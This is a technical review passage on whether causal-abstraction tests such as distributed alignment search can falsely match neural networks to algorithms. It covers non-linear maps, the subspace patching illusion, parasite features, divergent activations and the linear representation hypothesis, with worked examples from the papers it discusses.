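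The table gives the predictions for all 16 combinations, with the copying algorithm's output before the slash and the conjunction algorithm's after it.

| Base | v from (0,0) | v from (0,1) | v from (1,0) | v from (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| (1,0) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| (1,1) | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

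The algorithms make opposite predictions for seven of the swaps, so an experiment ought to be able to choose between them.

Suppose the network's hidden layer copies the input, h = (x₁, x₂), and the rest of the network answers 1 if h₁ and h₂ differ by more than 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Under the identity map, with v in the first neuron, the network behaves as the copying algorithm predicts in all 16 cases and as the conjunction algorithm predicts in only nine, so the swaps distinguish between the two algorithms. The conjunction algorithm's predictions also match in only nine cases when v is in the second neuron.

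If φ can be any invertible map, it can send the activations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) to the coordinates (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), with the first coordinate standing for v. Replacing v in the base (1,0) with its value from the source (1,1) then gives the coordinates (4,3), which no input produces. A researcher who favours the copying algorithm needs the answer 1 and can choose a φ whose inverse sends (4,3) to the activation (5,0), whose entries differ. One who favours the conjunction algorithm needs the answer 0 and can choose a φ whose inverse sends (4,3) to (5,5), whose entries are equal.

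Each researcher can handle the 11 other mixtures in the same way, using (6,0), (7,0) and so on where the answer should be 1, and (6,6), (7,7) and so on where it should be 0. Both maps are invertible and leave ordinary runs unchanged. Both algorithms then have an IIA of 100 per cent on the same network, although they contradict each other on seven swaps. This is possible because "put v from (1,1) into (1,0)" is a different physical change to the network under each map. Neither algorithm rules out any result, so by the standard of falsifiability neither claim has been tested.

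### Experiments on hierarchical equality

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. DAS has to learn its map from a limited sample of swaps, using a RevNet of limited size. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested how well learned maps work in practice.

Sutter and colleagues began with hierarchical equality. Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had three layers of 16 neurons and, after training, answered more than 99 per cent of cases correctly. They then fitted identity maps, orthogonal linear maps and ten-layer RevNets on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 others.

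The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the IIA again fell in the third layer, whether the algorithm had only the left equality or both. With the RevNet, both algorithms scored close to 100 per cent in every layer. The RevNet results therefore do not support the idea that the equalities are separate only early in the network.

By itself, this could mean that the RevNet is the better tool, since the third layer might store the equalities in a curved form that a linear map cannot isolate. Networks with random weights allow a stricter test, because they have learned nothing about equality. With the most complex map, the algorithm that computes both equalities exceeded 80 per cent IIA on the first layer of such a network, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. As Sutter and colleagues trained the network, simpler maps gradually caught up with the most complex one.

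Sutter and colleagues also built networks for which they knew the correct explanation. The task had three pairs of objects, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair matched. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then returns "true" if either check succeeds. Another, And-Or, checks whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair matches, then returns "true" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer on ordinary runs. The researchers trained one network to store And-Or-And's variables in its second layer, and another to store And-Or's.

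With linear maps, DAS identified the right algorithm in both networks. The right algorithm scored almost perfectly in the second layer, while the wrong one reached about 75 per cent in the And-Or-And network and about 65 per cent in the And-Or network. With the more powerful RevNets, the gap almost vanished in the And-Or-And network and both algorithms scored perfectly in the And-Or network, so DAS mostly failed to rule out the wrong algorithm. These results are the paper's most direct evidence on whether DAS catches wrong explanations.

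### The algorithm that did not fit

One algorithm for hierarchical equality did not fit the trained network under any map tested. It stores the identity of the first object, x₁, and does everything else in a single final step. Its IIA stayed near 50 per cent with identity maps, linear maps and RevNets, which appears to contradict the theorem.

Sutter and colleagues first checked whether the network had discarded the information about x₁. They ran 1.28 million random inputs through it, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs with the same activation. They then measured how well the RevNet fitted its own training data. It reached at most 55 per cent with the usual 1.28 million training swaps, but more than 99 per cent with only 1,000. This is probably because a RevNet of this size can memorise a small set of swaps but cannot represent the complicated function that the full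 set requires.

The geometry of the activations suggests why the function is so complicated. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest inputs with different ones. In the raw input, they were only about twice as close. The network had pushed the inputs it treats alike close together without merging them, and a map that recovers x₁ has to pull them apart again.

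A test that uses a non-linear map of limited size can therefore still rule out an algorithm, but on this account the rejection depended on the size of the RevNet.

### Indirect object identification

Sutter and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on language models, using the indirect object identification task from Wang and colleagues (2023). The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The text always introduces two names, then repeats one as the giver. The correct answer is the other name.

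The algorithm under test has one inner variable, which records whether the names in a text follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, where A is the name that appears first and B is the other name. In ABAB, A gives something to B, and the algorithm outputs B. In ABBA, B gives something to A, and it outputs A. Swapping the variable between texts with different patterns should make the model name the other person.

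Sutter and colleagues used four models from the Pythia suite, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. The models have 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learn the task. In each model, they intervened on the middle layer, assigned half of the coordinates to the variable, and trained the map on a million swaps.

With RevNets, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though these models had random weights and could not do the task or produce sensible text. It also matched the trained models, but less well for the 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task. Those two scored higher before training than after it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models bunch together in a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the necessary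 information.

They also followed the 410M model through its training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task. A four-layer RevNet did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect match only later in training. The linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

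Finding these maps took some care. For the untrained 31M model, the map's training loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then dropped suddenly. Stopping at step 5,000 would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm didn't fit. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410M model, they found no good map for one run that had learned the task, which they attribute to a lack of tuning.

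### What the random networks add to the theorem

The results for random networks don't follow from the theorem, because it assumes a network that solves the task and these networks do not. They do answer the practical objection that nobody will ever run into the bizarre, infinitely detailed map used in the proof. The experiments show that ordinary gradient descent finds misleading maps with RevNets of moderate size, and that these maps work on swaps outside the training set. However, the experiments cover only a handful of algorithms and fairly small networks, and the match with the random Pythia model disappeared when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data.

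A network can fail a task and still score 100 per cent on a test of how it does the task. The proof suggests why. The network's own competence matters for runs in which nothing changes, but IIA in these experiments counts only runs with a swap. After a swap, φ⁻¹ determines which activation the later layers receive. A random network can therefore pass without any knowledge of English, as long as some activations make one name the more likely output and others make the other name more likely. The map can learn which activations do which.

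Checking a network's ordinary accuracy is therefore useful but not sufficient. It would have exposed the random networks and the two small Pythia models, but not the wrong algorithm in the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use And-Or-And or And-Or, since those networks answered more than 99.9 per cent of cases correctly.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers permit only linear maps, their test can reject algorithms, but it will miss any variable that the network stores non-linearly. Permitting more complicated maps may reveal such variables, but may also match the network to algorithms it doesn't run. The definition of causal abstraction gives no principle for deciding how complicated a map may be. Researchers had much the same argument about probes and never settled it.

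How much a linear restriction leaves out depends on how often networks use non-linear encodings. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. The lack of known examples in language models gives some support for using linear maps, but most searches for causal variables in these models have used linear methods, which would tend to miss non-linear representations.

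In the 410M Pythia model, the linear map's score rose as the model learned the task, while the eight-layer RevNet's score was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map was measuring something real about the model and the RevNet was not. This inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally. The linear map's score could rise even if the model does not pick the right name in the way the algorithm describes, because any map that draws on the model's own ability to pick the name should do better as that ability improves.

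They advise deciding case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to think that a feature is linear can use only linear maps, and others will have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. But in some of their experiments, the linear map's IIA was higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task itself.

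## Linear maps and the false matches they still allow

Work since 2023 shows that linear maps also allow false matches, so researchers who restrict themselves to linear maps may miss non-linear variables and still can't trust every match they find. A linear map can combine a direction that carries information about the input with another that changes the output, even if the network never uses the first to set the second. Swapping the resulting coordinate can then have exactly the effect that a false algorithm predicts.

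### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described the problem for patches along a single direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch changes the base activation to

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v,

where v·h measures how far h extends along v. This is an interchange intervention with a rotation whose first new coordinate is v·h.

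The patch can change the output only if the two activations differ along v and the later layers respond to changes along v. Makelov and colleagues observed that v can get these two properties from two unrelated directions. Along the "causally disconnected" direction, activations differ between inputs, but the later layers do not respond to the difference. Along the "dormant" direction, activations are the same on all inputs, although the later layers would respond if they changed.

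Their toy network takes a number x, stores (x, 0, x) in three hidden neurons and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ passes the number on, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is always zero. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the first two neurons hold (1, 0) and (5, 0). These activations differ by 4/√2 along v = (1, 1)/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2) to the base and gives (3, 2). Since h₃ is still 1, the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the source's number.

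Copying h₁ or h₂ alone would have changed nothing. Copying their combination works because the difference in h₁ makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens on an ordinary run. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the network stores x in the direction v.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for a single direction that records which of the two names comes first. They searched the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its result, and the hidden neurons of one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside a transformer layer. This MLP contributes almost nothing to the task, according to an earlier analysis. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on its output.

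They measured how far each patch closed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At 100 per cent the average gap is zero, and above that the model scores the wrong name higher on average, which is the aim of the swap. They then removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the next step. For the residual stream, this was the part that doesn't affect three attention heads that use the names' order.

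| What was patched | MLP: gap closed | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: gap closed | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, and patching the whole activation slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, although an MLP that has learned nothing cannot be storing the order of the names.

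### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Several researchers who developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that a faithful direction will often lie partly in dimensions that the next layer does not use. Inputs can make a layer's activations vary in those dimensions as well as in the ones the next layer uses.

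They apply Makelov and colleagues' test to the toy network's faithful direction, (0, 0, 1). This direction is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does affect it. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the second component alone gives an output of 1.8, while patching along the full direction gives 5. They conclude that even the correct direction would count as an illusion under this test.

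This counterexample depends on the remainder being shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the remainder, and they expect this to strengthen their point. In this network, rescaling weakens it. Patching along the rescaled remainder gives the activation (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and both candidates therefore leave the same remainder after rescaling. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test separates faithful directions from misleading ones.

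Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in this example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would make the misleading direction the faithful one. They argue that in a real model this kind of rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP's neurons and the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. GPT-2 completes over 90 per cent of the sentences correctly, so they interpret an IIA of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find anything in the MLP. When they repeated the search, they got 4 per cent there and 70 per cent in the residual stream. They add that a patch can halve the gap between the two names without mattering, for example by lowering the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. This is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 typically gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, so halving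 its log-odds is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three with this much effect would together reliably change the answer.

In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in a larger GPT-2 model that changed one recalled fact into another, such as the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome. Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger here because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and scored it on the same pair, so DAS only had to find some way of returning the source's answer.

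The two groups agree that DAS finds the order of the names in the residual stream, and their measurements are similar. They disagree about what to call a patch that works through ignored dimensions. Wu and colleagues regard it as a discovery about the network's causal structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that it could be faithful only if MLPs throughout the network contained pairs of representations that exactly cancel each other, which they find implausible. If the claim is about what the network does on ordinary runs, the result with random weights favours Makelov and colleagues.

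*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes, as a safeguard, patching only subspaces that share little information with one another. In the toy network, the coordinates along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both equal x/√2, so each determines the other. A method that looks for independent subspaces would not divide the activation along these directions.

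### Parasite features

The illusion needs one direction that later layers ignore and another that is normally inactive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that false matches can occur without either direction. Sutter also led the work on unrestricted maps.

They begin with a thought experiment in which an English language model uses one direction to control whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose someone adds a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. Because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the new model behaves exactly like the old one. But if a researcher patches along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the verb-number direction, the subject's gender appears to control the verb's number. Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they already represent gender for other purposes, such as choosing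 between "he" and "she".

Sutter and colleagues call a direction discriminative if it separates the inputs into two classes, with projections above some threshold D for one class and below −D for the other. A steering direction controls the output, so the network gives one kind of answer when the activation's projection on it is above a threshold T and the other kind when the projection is below −T. A parasite feature is a match that an alignment map makes by linking a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the two are "causally independent" in the network.

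### The theorem for invertible linear maps

A rotation measures the difference between source and base along v and applies the change along the same v. A general invertible linear map doesn't have this restriction. Its patches have the form

h′ = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) w,

where r is the first row of the map's matrix and w is the first column of the inverse matrix. These two vectors only have to satisfy r·w = 1. The map can therefore measure a difference along the discriminative direction and apply a much larger change along the steering direction.

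Suppose a network is adding two numbers, and an activation in it has two coordinates, (d, s). The value of d is between 0.9 and 1.1 when the sum involves carrying a one, and between −1.1 and −0.9 when it doesn't. The value of s is always 0. But if something pushes s above 2, the network writes the tens digit as if there were a carry, and if s is pushed below −2, it writes the digit as if there were none.

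The map φ(d, s) = (d, s − 2d) is linear and invertible. It sends the base (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) and the source (1, 0) to (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (1, 2), and applying the inverse map gives the activation (1, 4). Since s is now 4, the network answers as if there were a carry. Copying the coordinate changed d while holding s − 2d fixed, so s had to change too.

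Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can always match the network to the algorithm if three conditions hold:

1. A steering direction exists for the output that the algorithm's variable is supposed to control.
2. A discriminative direction exists for the input property that the variable is supposed to record.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and the classes are far enough apart relative to the spread within each class. Precisely, G/S > (M + T)/(2D), where G is the smallest distance between any activation's position along the steering direction and the nearer threshold, S is the largest spread within a class along the discriminative direction, and M is the largest size of any activation's projection on the steering direction.

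The third condition ensures that some amplification factor is large enough to change the answer when the inputs belong to different classes, but too small to change it when they belong to the same class. In the example, G = 2, S = 0.2, M = 0, T = 2 and D is about 0.9. The ratio on the left is 10 and the one on the right is about 1.1, so any factor between them works, including the factor of 2 used in the example.

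None of the conditions requires the network to use the discriminative direction to set the steering direction. The proof shows that a swap within a class never pushes an activation across a steering threshold. Its conclusion, that the network's output still matches the algorithm, follows only if the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary runs and smaller movements between the thresholds don't affect that answer. The conditions include neither assumption. A network that adds correctly meets the first, but one that never matches verbs to the subject's gender doesn't, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the gender example.

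### The stricter version for rotations

With a rotation, r and w are the same unit vector, so the map cannot amplify. In the example above, a rotation can move s by at most half the difference in d, or about 1. This is too little to cross a threshold at 2, but it would be enough if the threshold were 0.5.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a rotation can produce the same false match under stricter conditions. The classes must be far apart in absolute terms, with D > M + T, and the spreads within each class along the two directions must together be less than 2G. The proof as written subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which pushes the output the wrong way. If the two are added instead, the proof holds under the same conditions.

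Restricting DAS to rotations, as its developers originally did, therefore removes many false matches but is not guaranteed to remove them all. Whether any remain depends on distances inside the network being studied.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The researchers then swapped only the first coordinate.

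One experiment tested a deliberately absurd algorithm on the language model Pythia-1B. The algorithm outputs a singular verb if the subject is masculine and a plural verb if the subject is feminine, so "The man next to the counter" should lead to "is", and "The woman next to the counter" to "are". After training on 400 pairs of sentences, the linear map gave the subject's gender strong control over the verb's number on new sentences, with the largest effect in layer 4. A rotation alone had a less consistent effect.

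The results for two other models make it harder to blame the additional flexibility. Sutter and colleagues measured how much a swap raised the odds of the intended verb form over the original one. In Qwen2-1.5B, a swap at the best layer raised these odds about 17-fold with the more flexible map and 8-fold with the rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the increase was about 12-fold with both maps. Sutter and colleagues don't investigate why, but mention that rotations may find parasite features in GPT-2 Medium too.

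They built another false match in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". The model should judge the sentiment from the adjectives. The map instead made the model's judgment depend on whether the noun was about entertainment or food, and raised the odds of the intended answer by a factor of about 37.

### The carry-one variable in Llama-3.1-8B

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model uses a carry variable in addition, which is much more natural than the hypothesis that gender controls verb number in English. The algorithm adds the ones digits, records in the carry variable whether the result exceeds 9, and raises the tens digit by one if so. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the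 base's answer from 91 to 81.

Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 per cent of two-digit sums right, but rotations fail to find the carry variable. The slightly more flexible map finds it, most clearly in layer 20. This could mean that the model stores the carry in a form that a rotation cannot isolate.

Sutter and colleagues then trained the map to link the same carry information to other changes in the answer, making it rise or fall by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. Every version was at least 96.6 per cent accurate. These matches are false, because no sensible addition algorithm changes the answer by 7 because of a carry. The high score for a change of 10 is poor evidence for the carry algorithm, since the method would have produced a high score whether or not the network used that algorithm. The match for 10 could still be real.

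### Intervention landscapes

To find out how the map achieves its score, Sutter and colleagues examined the two coordinates it had learned. They chose points across the plane these coordinates define, moved a randomly selected prompt's activation to each point, and recorded how the model's answer changed. They then plotted the plane, coloured by the change in output, and marked where the original prompts lie.

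If the model uses these coordinates to represent the carry, sums with a carry should lie in a region that makes the model answer as if there were a carry. Moving a sum without a carry into that region should raise the model's answer by 10. For ordinary subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects did lie in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs.

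In the carry landscape, by contrast, sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where moving an activation had no effect on the answer. The regions that raised or lowered the answer by 10 were further out along the other diagonal. Moving the activation for a sum without a carry to where sums with a carry normally lie would therefore leave the answer unchanged. The gender landscape had the same structure.

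Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the two directions are perpendicular in the parasitic landscapes. This is less informative than it seems, because the plot uses the coordinates that the map learned, and a linear map can change angles. It is better to check whether the prompts lie inside the regions that produce their own answers, since that does not depend on angles. But this test covers only two dimensions, and the model could combine them with copies of the carry elsewhere in the activation.

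### Ablating the carry subspace

Sutter and colleagues also removed the two-dimensional subspace from the activations in layer 20. This lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, accuracy over ten trials was 99.12 ± 0.13 per cent.

If the model relied on this subspace alone for the carry, removing it should have caused errors in many of the sums that need one. A fall of 0.3 percentage points rules that out. But the result is still below the average of the random trials by about two and a half times the stated margin. The subspace may contribute slightly to the carry, or the ablation may have disturbed something nearby.

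The ablation also cannot show that the model normally ignores the subspace, because backup components may have compensated for the ablation, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence does support their conclusion that the subspace is not necessary for addition. The landscape and the nine nonsensical matches are stronger evidence that the map picks out something other than the model's carry variable.

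### What makes two directions independent

The definition of a parasite feature requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues do not formally define independence. They use the term informally for directions that "operate independently" in the model, and they think two conditions are jointly sufficient for it in general. The first condition, on the data, is that the directions stand for conceptually unrelated things, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. The second, on the computation, is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect where the steering direction's thresholds lie.

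The condition on the data resolves the gender case but not the carry, because carrying a one and adding 10 to the answer are obviously related. The condition on the computation is hard to check because a later layer might combine the two directions only on some inputs, or two interactions in the model might normally cancel out. Sutter and colleagues also say their conditions are not necessary, so directions that fail them could still be independent.

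The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists under certain geometric conditions, whether or not the network connects the two directions. When they hold, a researcher can't tell from a high IIA whether the network connects the directions, and needs separate evidence about how it does so. For a hypothesis as plausible as the carry, collecting that evidence is most of the work of explaining the mechanism. Showing that one match is parasitic doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since the model might still store the variable non-linearly.

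### Activations that the network never produces

Both kinds of false match depend on what happens when a patch creates an unusual activation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues show that such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They prove that patching eventually produces points outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also measured a clear difference between natural and patched activations for three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

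A divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. It is called "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

In one of their examples, a small network assigns an activation to class A if any of three ReLU units is active. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and is zero for every natural activation. The researchers add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B activation of (0, 0, 1, 0). Only the third unit is then active, at 0.5, so it alone makes the network output "A". When they add the same vector to the other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), the network outputs "A" because of the first unit, which also contributes to that output for natural class A activations. Only the second case shows anything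 about how the network normally recognises class A.

A divergence can also affect a network's output only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a context signal to this network, the same patch produced class A while the signal was weak and a third class once the signal passed 0.75. Without the patch, the signal would have had to reach 1 to produce the third class. An experiment that sampled only weak signals would have missed this effect.

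Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. A change that the rest of the network cancels out is harmless to a claim about which directions affect the output, but it may invalidate a claim about individual neurons. Grant and colleagues therefore doubt that a single list of harmless divergences could exist, and they have no general method for identifying the harmful ones. They offer a training penalty for DAS that pushes patched activations toward natural ones with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, the penalty cut the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering the IIA. They warn that smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways.

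Closeness to natural activations does not rule out parasite features. The steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs, so a patch can produce an activation that looks natural but that the network would never produce for the input being patched.

### Detecting successes that use the wrong mechanism

Testing whether distance can expose a false match requires cases where the right verdict is known. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushes the model beyond its natural range. Switching them off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

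They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a success that used the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of distance from natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so successes that relied on a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the other successes. On subject–verb agreement, the same measures never scored above 0.62.

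DAS tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range, 81 to 100 per cent of DAS's successes relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this share from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent. But when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the genuine direction, it still reported successes, and the penalty did not remove them.

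Their own detection method forces each neuron in the later layers to stay within the range it shows on natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears. It scored at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A variant that also accounts for combinations did better in some models, but no version was reliable.

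Liu and Chen also applied the method to unmodified models, which gives some evidence of how common these false matches are. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful interventions on subject–verb agreement relied on such neurons, but only when DAS had to avoid the main directions in the activations. This suggests that crude hidden pathways are rare in ordinary use, at least in the older models. But the check would largely miss a parasite feature that steers the model while keeping every neuron within its usual range.

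## What is known about how networks encode features

A researcher who uses a linear map to test whether a network implements an algorithm assumes that the network stores the algorithm's variables linearly. Independent evidence for this assumption would make a poor match stronger evidence against the algorithm, because the choice of a linear map would be a less likely cause of the mismatch.

Researchers need a precise claim to look for such evidence, but according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, they use the hypothesis's name for at least two claims. The strong version is that networks represent all their features as directions, so a single counterexample would refute it. The weak version is that networks represent some features this way. It is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the features they meant.

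The survey proposes a narrower claim about one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of inputs. The activations h carry the feature in linear form if, for some matrix W and vector b, Wh + b predicts the feature with an average error within a chosen tolerance. That later layers use this linear form is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

### Probes, steering and concept removal

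Linear probes test whether a feature can be read from a network's activations with a linear function. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a model trained to predict moves in Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent accuracy in a middle layer.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert ownership into colour, but the conversion is an XOR, which a linear function can't compute. The same board representation can therefore look linear or non-linear depending on whether the researcher looks for ownership or colour. An algorithm described in terms of colour might fail a linear test that an equivalent algorithm described in terms of ownership would pass.

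Steering tests how a direction affects the output. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a direction in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that a given property of the input normally sets it. Sutter and colleagues used this limitation to build their parasite features.

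In concept removal, researchers delete a feature and test which abilities the network loses. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fit a linear probe, project out the direction it uses, and repeat until linear probes can no longer detect the feature. If the network then loses an ability, the deleted directions probably mattered, although they may have carried other features too. A network that keeps the ability may still be using a non-linear form of the feature that the procedure left intact.

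### Why training might produce linear directions

A theory of training could support linear encoding without relying on linear methods. A language model's last step is linear, because the model scores each token by multiplying its final activation by a vector for that token. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an argument that using gradient descent to train a model to predict the next token naturally leads to linear representations. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* says that proofs of this kind cover only the final layer. Nobody has yet explained why experiments tend to find the clearest linear features in middle layers, while most of the non-linear features that survey lists come from the last layer.

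Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, track a direction as it forms. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. For each colour, they take the vector from the network's average representation of a circle to its average representation of a square. Their measure α is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If α is 1, "square" has the same direction in both colours, which meets the usual definition of a linear concept.

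They solve for α exactly in a network without non-linearities. The answer depends on two patterns in the data. The shape pattern separates squares from circles. The mixed pattern separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles, so it reveals the shape only to someone who knows the colour. If ν is the strength of the mixed pattern divided by the strength of the shape pattern, a network with one hidden layer ends training with

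α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the training targets. With νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α is only 1/3. If either ν is zero, α is 1. Targets that label shape and colour separately have ν_y = 0, but the targets in next-token prediction are noisier. More layers raise the final α when the targets are cleaner than the inputs, and small initial weights can keep α close to 1 for a long time even if it eventually falls.

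Non-linearities weaken the effect. Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks, ReLU and a smoother alternative never increase the size of α and generally reduce it. They tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model, by removing the non-linearity from one MLP. This raised α for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish, but improved probe accuracy on new words by only about one percentage point on average.

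The exact solutions assume two binary concepts, symmetrical data and an output layer that is always optimal. They explain how training can produce linear directions, but they don't establish that a particular variable in a language model is encoded along one. They also suggest that linearity comes in degrees and depends on the training data, so an argument from training alone cannot justify linear maps for every feature.

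### Sequences stored by magnitude

The best-supported counterexample to the strong hypothesis comes from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single activation as its memory. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The networks had 48 to 1,024 neurons, and each repeated at least 95 per cent of the sequences perfectly.

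The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace. They tested this with a version of DAS that also learned how many coordinates to give each position. This approach failed on the smaller networks, so they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. That failed on the smallest networks too, so they examined the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the memory. In a network with 64 neurons, all the gates closed gradually and together, which suggested that the network stored later symbols in the same directions as earlier ones, but at a smaller scale.

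Decimal digits work in a similar way. The sequence 3, 5, 2 can be stored as the single number 0.352. To read the 5, one first has to identify the largest part, 0.3, and subtract it. Adding 0.02 changes the 5 to a 7, but no multiple of 0.352 isolates the 5. Csordás and colleagues call this kind of encoding an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one symbol to reach the next.

To test the idea, they replaced a symbol by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors,

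h′ = h + sⱼ(E_new − E_old),

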